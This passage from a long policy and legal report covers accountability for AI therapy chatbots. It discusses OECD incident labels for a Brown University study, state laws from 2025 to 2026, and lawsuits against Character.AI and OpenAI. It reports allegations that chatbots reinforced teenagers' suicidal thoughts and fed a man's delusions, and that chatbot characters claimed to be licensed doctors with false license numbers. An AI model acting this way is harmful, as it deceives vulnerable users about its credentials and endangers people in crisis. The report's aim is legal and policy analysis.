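- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Perset and Aranda count harm as an AI incident even when it isn't severe. They have a separate category, the serious AI incident, for deaths and serious harm to health. They class near misses as hazards, along with risks that could lead to an incident.

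If a real user had received the 3:30 a.m. reply from the Brown paper and it had made their depression worse, that would count as an incident. If the reply had contributed to their death, it would count as a serious incident. If they had closed the app and called a friend instead, it would count as a near miss, which is classed as a hazard.

### One study, two labels

The OECD's entry dated 21 October 2025, *AI Chatbots Systematically Violate Mental Health Ethics, Study Finds*, is labeled an incident. According to its summary, the violations "have caused psychological harm." The explanation below the summary bases the label on harms that are "occurring and documented," but it also describes violations that "can" affect users' mental health and harms that are "potentially" health-related.

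The OECD's entry dated 2 March 2026, *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Counseling Pose Ethical and Safety Risks*, is labeled a hazard. The stated reason is that "no actual harm or incident is reported," only plausible risks and a need for safeguards.

The Brown study appears twice in the monitor, once as an incident and once as a hazard, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles will probably become a separate event, and the March coverage came 132 days after the first entry. The monitor's comparison of similar summaries could still have joined the two entries, but it didn't. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that news about an incident often appears months or years afterwards, so the short window probably splits many single incidents across several entries.

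The difference in labels is harder to explain. The October and March articles used different words for the same findings, and a language model can also classify similar texts differently by chance. A caption in Brown University's release may have contributed. Its wording, that chatbots occasionally "amplify feelings of rejection," sounds as if somebody had felt rejected, but the caption describes a reply that the client never saw.

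Hazard is the right label because the study documents replies that could plausibly make things worse for a person in distress. It is poor evidence that anyone was harmed, since Iftikhar and colleagues simulated the 27 sessions to avoid harming real participants. In consultation with the research ethics board, they classed the project as research not involving human subjects.

The best argument for the incident label is that the peer counselors were real people who often brought their own problems to the models. One of them told colleagues that some replies were isolating and confusing. Because the definition sets no minimum severity, even a mild setback would count. But the paper doesn't report that any counselor's health got worse, and the counselors were testing prompts they had written themselves, which is quite different from seeking help.

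The October explanation also mentions human rights violations, but that doesn't justify the label. Under the OECD's definition, breaking a rule counts only if the rule is a law that protects certain rights, and the APA's ethics code isn't such a law.

There is a better case for moving the study up to "serious hazard," a category for AI systems that could plausibly cause death or serious harm to health. That label would be reasonable because some of the failures came in conversations about suicidal thoughts, but the March entry lists only psychological harm.

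### The same confusion in other entries

The monitor has treated similar studies inconsistently. Stanford researchers found that therapy chatbots sometimes validated delusions and missed crises, and the OECD classified this as an incident in *AI Therapy Chatbots Give Dangerous and Stigmatizing Mental Health Advice* (2025). Its explanation, that such failures "can cause or exacerbate harm," is close to the definition of a hazard.

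The OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) is also labeled an incident, although the patients were simulated. It lists nine news articles, each labeled an incident with its own explanation. One explanation treats bad behavior in testing scenarios as "realized harm." Others mention a lawsuit over a suicide, which may well be an incident but is separate from the tests. Taking the most common label is supposed to catch mistakes, but it can't catch one that the model makes about every article. These labels show no sign of an OpenAI model being biased in favor of OpenAI's products.

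The incident label is better supported when the news concerns real people. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) covers a study of 54,000 Danish mental health patients, and the OECD's *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits* (2026) covers reports of self-harm and wrongful-death suits in the United States. Even then, the label implies that the chatbots contributed to the harm, which is one of the things the families in the lawsuits have to prove.

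An OECD monitor entry dated 9 August 2026 contradicts itself. Its title is *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Therapy Cause Harm to Patients in California*, and its summary also says that chatbots have caused harm. But the monitor classifies the event as a hazard, explaining that there is "no direct evidence of harm occurring." This can happen because one model writes the title and summary from three articles while another chooses the label. The entry concerns a push for legislation in California and doesn't mention the Brown study, whose entries date from October and March.

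The explanations make the errors easy to spot, so anyone using the monitor should read the explanation as well as the title, and preferably the articles too.

### What a listing does

An entry in the monitor records that the press covered something. The monitor's published method does not include questioning the developer, testing the chatbot or contacting anyone who was harmed. No company has to respond to an entry or change its product because of one. The "Accountability" tag on both entries about the Brown study only names a principle that the story touches on.

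The monitor performs none of the five functions that boards and courts perform for therapists. Like a licensing board's public record, it is a searchable list of things that went wrong. But the California psychology board investigates before it disciplines anyone, while an entry in the monitor requires only a group of news articles and a few days of automatic processing.

The monitor can still be useful for following public attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks which themes gain or lose coverage. The second Brown entry is correct for that purpose, because the press did return to the study in March. But counting either entry as a harm would be misleading, because both describe the same study, in which no patient took part.

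The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which would base some entries on tested evidence. It is also developing an open submission process, which would let harmed users put a case on record without waiting for a journalist to write about it. They would still have to go elsewhere for an investigation or compensation.

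## State laws on therapy chatbots, 2025 to 2026

Before the Brown paper came out, three states had given an agency the power to investigate complaints about AI therapy and fine companies, powers the OECD's monitor lacks. Utah's law took effect in May 2025, Nevada's in July and Illinois's in August. Iftikhar and colleagues mention only the Illinois law, so people in those three states had slightly more legal protection in October 2025 than the paper's argument suggested.

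### Illinois: only licensed people may offer therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) bars individuals, corporations and other entities from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, through internet-based AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy very broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health. It exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy.

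Peer support means help from people who have lived with a mental health condition or recovered from substance use, and it can't include clinical intervention. A chatbot has no such experience, so its maker can't use the peer support exemption. The peer counselors in the Brown study might not qualify either, because they used CBT techniques.

The act also restricts how licensed professionals use AI. These professionals may use it for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent first if the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, write treatment plans unless they review them, or "detect emotions or mental states." Read literally, the ban on detection arguably covers software that flags suicidal messages for a clinician, so an Illinois therapist couldn't use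 the kind of flagging that makes human monitoring of a chatbot affordable.

The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate any suspected violation. After a hearing, it can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The department receives the money, and the act does not give harmed users a right to sue.

The act doesn't explain what counts as one violation. If each conversation is a violation, a company that held 1,000 conversations with people in Illinois could owe up to $10 million. If offering the app is a single violation, the company could owe at most $10,000, less than a third of the costs the psychologist in Lodi had to repay the California board.

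### Nevada: limits on claims and design

Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars anyone who operates or provides an AI system from stating or implying that the system can deliver professional mental health care, and from knowingly programming it to say so. The ban also covers any "component, feature, avatar or embodiment" presented as a therapist, counselor or doctor. That wording closely fits Character.AI's THERAPIST persona, although the platform could argue that it didn't knowingly program a character someone else wrote.

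Nevada also prohibits offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. A purpose-built chatbot with a standing CBT prompt probably meets that description. As in Illinois, self-help products are exempt if they don't claim to provide professional care.

Clinicians in Nevada may use AI for administrative work but not in care they provide directly to a patient, and they must check AI-generated session notes for accuracy. Breaking these rules is unprofessional conduct, for which their licensing board can discipline them. Nevada's public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a school counselor, psychologist or social worker.

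The state can sue a company for up to $15,000 per violation, which goes into the state's general fund, but the act doesn't let harmed users sue. The Division of Public and Behavioral Health enforces the act, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by a wellness app company. The division must also publish advice on finding professional care and free or cheap help in a crisis.

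The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers says in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it led the campaign for the law. Its members have a financial interest in keeping chatbots out of their work, though they may still be right about the risks. *Nevada's ban on AI therapists*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, says the bill began as a narrow ban on AI counseling in schools and argues that the law could prematurely deny people a safe and effective treatment. That would be a serious loss for adults who can't find a therapist, although Therabot's good results came with staff supervision.

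### Utah: therapy chatbots allowed, with conditions

Utah permits therapy chatbots and regulates the companies that supply them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), which began as HB 452, defines a mental health chatbot as one that uses generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist, and that its supplier presents, or a reasonable person would regard, as able to provide therapy or help with mental health conditions. Because the definition requires generative AI, it excludes scripted programs such as the early Woebot.

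The supplier must make the chatbot disclose that it is AI and not a human before someone first uses it, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. The supplier may not sell what users type or share it with third parties, with a few exceptions, such as contractors who help run the chatbot. It also may not use people's messages to choose which products to advertise to them.

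The Division of Consumer Protection can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation or take it to court, which can order the company to give up money it made by breaking the law and pay it to injured consumers. A user might recover some of what a company earned by selling their conversations, but the user can't start the case. A company can defend itself by showing that it wrote, followed and filed a safety policy that meets the law's requirements, as the National Law Review explains.

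None of the duties in this chapter concern the quality of the counseling, so a chatbot that identifies itself as AI and keeps users' data private can comply with them while giving terrible advice.

### The laws of 2026

Many states regulated AI even though President Trump had warned them not to, as Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Five more states passed laws that the press has described as bans on AI therapy.

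Tennessee's law is less than a page long. It prohibits anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing it to the public as able to act as a qualified mental health professional. Its most important provision is a private right of action, which lets a harmed person sue under the statute without waiting for officials to act. LexBlog (2026) gives the effective date as 1 July, and Moen gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation.

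Maine took an approach closer to Illinois's. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds sections to the state's licensing and commercial laws. It bars anyone from offering therapy through internet-based AI unless a licensed professional provides the service. Orrick, a law firm, lists exceptions for approved research and for AI that federal health officials have authorized.

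A violation in Maine can count as an unfair trade practice. According to the law firm Verrill's (2025) note on an earlier Maine chatbot law, the attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation, and consumers can sue if they can show financial harm. Someone who had paid for a subscription might be able to show this, but someone who felt worse after using a free chatbot would probably struggle to.

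Vermont's law prohibits corporations and other entities from offering mental health services to the public, including through AI, unless a mental health professional provides them. Digital Health Insights (2026) notes an exception for approved research. Moen says Rhode Island copied the Illinois law almost word for word and that Rhode Island's version took effect in June 2026. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives the date as 1 January 2027.

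California's legislature passed SB 903, which would have let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy (Ibarra, *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*, 2026). The governor vetoed it, according to The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026).

### Colorado's two sets of rules

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), in force since August, separates the regulation of clinicians from that of products more clearly than the other laws do.

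The rules for clinicians are part of the state's licensing law, so a therapist who breaks them can face discipline. A therapist may not let AI communicate therapeutically with a client unless the therapist is taking part in real time. Reading the transcript afterwards isn't enough. The therapist must also get written consent before AI records a session, and can't turn away a client who refuses.

The rules for products are part of consumer protection law and apply to everyone. A chatbot's advertising, interface and outputs may not suggest that its replies come from a licensed therapist or are equivalent to a therapist's services. They also may not claim that it provides psychotherapy or that its conversations are as confidential as those with a therapist. Self-help, coaching, journaling and safety-planning tools are exempt if they don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly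 disclose that they do not replace clinical care.

Colorado's ban on AI therapy without a therapist present applies to people who may lawfully provide psychotherapy in the state, which normally excludes software companies. This is narrower than Becker's Behavioral Health's report that the law "prohibits AI therapy chatbots" and one sponsor's description of it as prohibiting AI from independently providing therapy to a patient. The act limits what a software company can claim, but it doesn't settle whether software can practice psychotherapy. The company might still face a charge of practicing without a license under older law.

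Rules for clinicians can do little about the accountability gap, because therapists already answered to licensing boards. The rules do prevent a therapist from handing a client to a chatbot and then blaming the software. The act exempts clinicians from liability for defects that are the developer's fault and leaves the developer's liability to consumer protection law.

### Why published counts of bans differ

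In November 2026, Becker's Hospital Review counted seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). Moen had counted six in October, and Tobey, Carr and Atleson had found at least eight in September (*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Together the three lists name nine states.

| State | Main rule for companies | Ruder | Moen | Tobey and colleagues |
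|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rhode Island | Much the same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vermont | Much the same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maine | Much the same | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nevada | No claims to provide care, and no system specifically programmed for it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tennessee | No claims to be a qualified professional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
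| Colorado | No claims to provide psychotherapy or its equivalent | Yes | No | No |
| Utah | Disclosure, privacy and advertising duties | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delaware | Limits on claims to provide care | No | No | Yes |

Ruder counts bans, including two laws that only restrict what companies claim. Moen counts laws aimed at mental health chatbots, as do Tobey and colleagues, so both counts include Utah, which doesn't ban any chatbots. Moen also left out any statute he couldn't read in an official source, which may explain why his count omits Maine. Tobey and colleagues discuss a different Colorado law, which covers chatbots in general.

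Four states, Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont, ban companies from offering AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. Nevada is a fifth if its rule against specifically programmed systems counts as such a ban.

### Chatbots that claim a license

A false license is the easiest violation to prove, because officials can look up the number. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's existing bans on false health care credentials to companies that develop or deploy AI. It covers a chatbot's functions as well as its advertising. The relevant licensing board has jurisdiction, so someone in California can report a chatbot that claims to be a psychologist to the board that disciplines psychologists. This is a narrow exception to the argument that chatbot users have no board to turn to. However, the Board of Psychology already has too few analysts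 to handle the complaints it receives about people.

Pennsylvania has gone further in practice. In February 2026, a task force in its Department of State began looking for chatbots posing as licensed professionals, and its work led to a lawsuit against Character.AI in May. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, then looked for the same behavior on other sites. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all claimed to be licensed doctors and gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when asked. On some sites, the reporter first had to create the doctor by writing a description, so a company could argue that the reporter invented the character, although the system still supplied the false license number.

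The Pennsylvania case is typical of enforcement so far. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes attorneys general relying on long-standing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws. No fine under the new therapy statutes of Illinois, Nevada or Utah appears to have become public by early December 2026. Most of the other states' therapy statutes had been in force for six months at most, so it is too early to say whether agencies are neglecting them. Companies may also have avoided fines by changing their products.

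Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a violation. Any reporter with an account can see a chatbot give a false license number, but usually can't see a bad reply in someone else's private conversation.

### Companion chatbot laws

A second group of laws, on companion chatbots, may cover many more people. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, compared 12 of them. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. In June, *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) listed 11 states, the same ones without Hawaii.

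All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI. They also require a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for referring that user to crisis services. In most of these states, a company must have the protocol in place before it can offer the chatbot. Some states extend the protocol to eating disorders, violence toward others or severe emotional crises.

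Oregon's law has the most demanding standard. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis number, the company has to provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices and expertise. That comes closer than the other state laws to a standard of care for software, since someone would have to ask clinicians what good practice is. Oregon also lets harmed people sue for statutory damages, according to Truyo's *AI is typing regulators are replying* (2026). The law fixes the amount of these damages, which would help users whose harm is hard to value in money.

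California's law, SB 243, also lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Before the bill passed, legislators narrowed it considerably and it lost some of its supporters, according to Governing.

Most of these laws give extra protection to minors. Connecticut will forbid companies to offer minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably provide mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions. Legislators evidently considered the risk to teenagers more serious than the loss of help from these chatbots, although the RAND survey suggests that many teenagers value it.

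### Whether the laws cover ChatGPT

The therapy laws mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots. Nevada's law applies to systems that are "specifically programmed", which probably excludes an assistant built to do almost anything. Tennessee's law covers what a company represents to the public, and a user's private request for a chatbot to act as a therapist isn't a public representation.

It is less clear whether the Illinois law covers ChatGPT. The law defines therapy by what a service is for, so OpenAI could argue that it offers a general assistant and that the user chose to discuss depression. The state could answer that OpenAI knows people use ChatGPT this way and has hired clinicians to improve its replies to them. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, because the act covers providing, advertising or offering therapy and exempts self-help resources that don't purport to be therapy. But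 a company would weaken that defense by advertising its general chatbot as good for anxiety.

Utah's definition might cover more chatbots than its drafters expected. A reasonable person could well believe that ChatGPT can help someone manage anxiety, whatever OpenAI says about its purpose. If that belief is enough, and the conversation resembles one with a therapist, the law's disclosure and privacy duties would apply.

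The companion laws are more likely to cover general-purpose chatbots. Most apply to chatbots with humanlike features that sustain a relationship over multiple conversations, as an assistant that remembers its users arguably does. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover systems that simulate human conversation. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* says Nebraska's law requires any conversational AI service to identify itself as AI and bars it from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care. These laws also have exceptions, and Fox and Shah (2026) suggest in *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* that the exceptions may be the most important part of that state's law.

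The therapy laws therefore mainly affect small companies that sell therapy chatbots. The products that most people use for support may instead fall under the laws on companion chatbots.

### The 3:30 a.m. reply under four of the laws

Suppose an app sold as an AI counselor gave a lonely client in Chicago the reply from the Brown paper. The company would have broken Illinois law by offering the app, no matter how good the reply was. The reply itself was the most lawful one the chatbot could have given, because it declined the role of therapist and referred the client to a human. The state could fine the company, but the client would get nothing. If the client had instead prompted ChatGPT to act as a counselor, the law probably wouldn't apply.

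Utah's rules would require the app's maker to tell the client they were talking to AI and to keep the message private. If it did both, the reply would not break those rules. The app would break Colorado's product rules only if its advertising or interface presented it as a therapist, since the reply itself does not.

California's SB 243 comes closest to addressing what the psychologists objected to. It requires a companion chatbot to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, and this reply gave no crisis number. But the client's message, as printed, probably isn't explicit enough to trigger that requirement. If the client had mentioned self-harm elsewhere in the session, omitting the number could be a violation, and the client could sue if they could show an injury.

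None of the four laws would penalize the chatbot for refusing so abruptly, though a psychology board could have considered whether the same refusal by a psychologist was abandonment. Oregon's law might apply from 2027 if the client had kept expressing suicidal thoughts after getting a hotline number, since a chatbot that only repeated its apology would hardly be providing additional intervention.

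### Who shapes the bills

Several states considered nearly identical chatbot bills in 2026. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found details in their wording that favor companies. Under Hawaii's bill, a company had to make the disclosures for children only if it had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Arizona's covered only minors with an account. Some safety advocates argue that a company could avoid such a rule when a child uses a free chatbot without registering, even if it had good reason to suspect the user was a child. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to the provisions for different reasons.

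NPR reported in September 2026 on Google's role in drafting state chatbot bills. Companies can give legislators technical advice they need and may improve a bill, but a company that could be sued under the law also has an interest in who may sue, how much it must know before it is liable, and which products are exempt. Those details determine whether a harmed user can do anything. A bill can require a disclosure and a crisis protocol and still leave enforcement solely to a busy attorney general's office. One person told Transformer that in many states the attorney general "frequently has to ask for money."

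The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), drafted by consumer advocates at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and supported by consumer and survivors' groups in several states, treats chatbots as products and would not outlaw them. This approach focuses on whether a company sold something unsafe, which avoids the argument about whether software can practice therapy.

Licensed professionals, including the Nevada social workers, have also influenced these laws. They prefer rules that reserve therapy for people with licenses, while companies tend to prefer disclosure duties that only the state can enforce. Someone who got a bad reply from a chatbot would probably want a right to sue, but most of the therapy statutes don't include one.

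### Talk therapy as speech

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court made it easier for a company fined for providing therapy by chatbot to argue that the state is punishing speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning therapy that aims to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado defended the ban as a regulation of medical treatment. The court ruled eight to one that, as applied to Chiles's talk therapy, the ban regulated speech according to the viewpoint expressed, and it sent the case back for lower courts to apply much stricter review.

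After that ruling, a state can't defend every limit on talk therapy by calling therapy a treatment. This could matter in Illinois, where the act counts guidance, reassurance and empathy as therapeutic communication, all of which a chatbot delivers in words.

Unlike Colorado's law, the Illinois law doesn't favor one viewpoint, because it bars unsupervised chatbots from providing therapy whatever advice they give. Justice Elena Kagan wrote separately in *Chiles* that a viewpoint-neutral law would pose a harder question. The case also concerned what a licensed counselor may say, whereas Illinois could argue that it is only deciding who may practice, as states have done for decades, and that a company can't avoid the licensing requirement by using software. A court would also have to decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech and, if so, whose speech it is.

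Illinois probably has the better argument, but its law is more open to legal challenge than the others. The rules in Tennessee and Utah look safer because states have long been able to punish false commercial claims and require companies to disclose simple facts. Legislators who want to avoid a lawsuit therefore have a reason to choose laws that do less about the quality of care.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

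Utah has tried another approach with prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments from a short list of topical medications to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review each decision after it is made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

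Utah lets the company earn looser supervision instead of declaring the software safe or unsafe in advance. If the system makes frequent mistakes, a physician should catch them while there are few patients. By contrast, an ordinary therapy chatbot in Utah can talk to thousands of people on its first day, as long as it discloses that it is AI.

The same stages could work for a therapy chatbot. A psychologist might approve every reply to the first 100 clients, then read transcripts, then sample them. But therapy would be a harder test than acne treatment, where the condition is visible and a physician can compare a prescription with a short list of acceptable ones. The two psychologists who scored the Brown team's 27 sessions couldn't agree on whether GPT-4 or the human counselors did better. Reviewers would probably agree on whether a crisis number was missing, so a pilot could start by checking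 for that. Even then, approving each reply before the client saw it would require a psychologist on duty overnight.

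## Lawsuits against chatbot companies, 2024 to 2026

People harmed by a chatbot can sue its maker without a new statute. Families have done so since October 2024 under ordinary tort law, which also covers injuries from car crashes and faulty ladders. They have won one important early ruling and reached several settlements whose terms aren't public. No jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of these cases by early December 2026, so it is still unclear whether a court will order a chatbot company to pay damages if it refuses to settle.

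### Suing over a product

Because malpractice law covers only professionals, families sue under two other legal theories, usually in the same complaint. In a negligence claim, they argue that the company was careless in designing, testing or warning about its chatbot. In a strict product liability claim, they argue that the product was defective, and the company can be liable even if it was careful.

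| | Malpractice | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must have gone wrong | Care below the profession's standard | Careless design, testing or warnings | A defect in the product |
| Usual defendants | The therapist, sometimes an employer | Any company whose carelessness contributed | Companies that made or sold the product |
| Who can usually sue | The client or the client's family | People the company could foreseeably hurt | Users, and often bystanders |

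All three require an injury and proof of what caused it.

Product liability law recognizes three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, which affect individual items, design defects, which affect every copy, and the lack of a warning. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a malpractice case, by contrast, the plaintiff normally has to prove the breach.

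Much of the argument about risks and benefits concerns whether a safer design was feasible. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports one family's allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI can't easily claim that a safer design was infeasible, although recognizing a suicidal user is harder than recognizing a request for song lyrics.

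Strict liability applies to products and not to services, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms, because the ideas in the book weren't a product. A chatbot company can likewise argue that its app is a service, or that harmful replies are ideas. Two US senators have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would settle the matter by applying product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

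Suicide makes causation especially hard to prove. Courts traditionally treated it as the person's own act, so a defendant's carelessness did not count as the legal cause of the death. They made an exception for defendants who had taken on the person's care, such as hospitals and therapists, because preventing suicide was part of their job. A chatbot company will argue that it never took on that responsibility. Families therefore usually allege that the chatbot encouraged the suicide or deepened the person's despair, not just that it failed to help.

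The chatbot doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm, but the defense can point to other possible causes, such as earlier depression, trouble at school or a gun in the house. Therapy clients often depend on the therapist's notes, but families in a chatbot case have an advantage because there may be a word-for-word record of every conversation. That record also helps the company if it contains dozens of hotline numbers.

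### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026). She also alleged that the company's chatbot had misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist (LegalReader, *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother*, 2026). The case was therefore mostly about an AI companion and partly about an AI counselor.

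The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output is speech, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. According to Futurism, she dismissed the claims of intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the product liability claims against the company, Google and both founders.

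A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore didn't decide whether the chatbot was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

The ruling was also narrower than some of its supporters suggested. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app itself, such as an alleged lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also left open whether the First Amendment applies. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025) conveyed this with the words "at least for now". The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that has represented families in these suits, took the ruling to mean that Character.AI's language model is a product and that the First Amendment doesn't apply.

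Free speech advocates thought the judge had left too much open. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the advocacy group FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that a company can't automatically appeal such a ruling immediately. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

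No appeals court ruled, because the parties settled. ABC 17 News reported that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed an agreement with all the defendants, who had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the agreement was still only "in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case. Jones, citing a later court document, dates the settlement and dismissal to October 2026. The January dismissal was probably provisional and the October one final.

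The five families presumably received money, but the settlements didn't establish what the chatbots did, and other judges don't have to follow Conway's ruling. A psychologist's insurer has to report settlements, but a chatbot company has no equivalent body to report to, so its private settlements can compensate families without starting an investigation.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

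Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), also names Samuel Altman, the company's chief executive, and unidentified employees and investors. It contains seven claims:

- strict liability for a design defect
- strict liability for failure to warn
- negligent design
- negligent failure to warn
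- violation of California's Unfair Competition Law
- wrongful death, for the family's own losses
- a survival action, which continues the claims Adam could have brought himself.

None of these is malpractice. Like other injury plaintiffs, the Raines have listed several theories because they need only one to succeed.

More suits followed, and in January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy considered whether to handle them together. The case list in an order from the Superior Court of California (2026) includes suits first filed in San Francisco, San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles. Murphy agreed to coordinate the cases over one plaintiffs' lawyer's objection, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). That article gives the number of cases as 13, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)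 gives it as 12. Murphy paused the cases until another judge took over.

Coordination lets families share the cost of documents and experts, which matters against a company as rich as OpenAI. But a single family may have to wait while lawyers argue over the others' cases. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that by July plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more. Swift thought the litigation could last for years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee in August, a year after the Raines filed. These cases may well be no faster than California's psychology board, which takes around three years to discipline someone.

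Some of the plaintiffs never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court about three weeks later (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. A therapist owes duties mainly to the client, although California also requires therapists to protect an identifiable person whom a client seriously threatens. In a product liability case, Adams's estate can argue that she was a foreseeable victim of a defective product.

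These cases are at different stages:

| Case | Main allegation | Leading ruling | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | A Character.AI chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Most claims could proceed (May 2025) | Settled, terms not public |
| Raine | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | Coordinated with similar suits (January 2026) | Pending |
| Adams estate | ChatGPT fed the delusions of the man who killed her | Coordinated with similar suits (January 2026) | Pending |
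| Soelberg estate | ChatGPT fed his delusions before the killing and his suicide | Court refused to dismiss or pause it (April 2026) | Pending |

The April ruling was procedural. Judge Richard Seeborg decided only that the federal case overlapped too little with the state case to justify halting it, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

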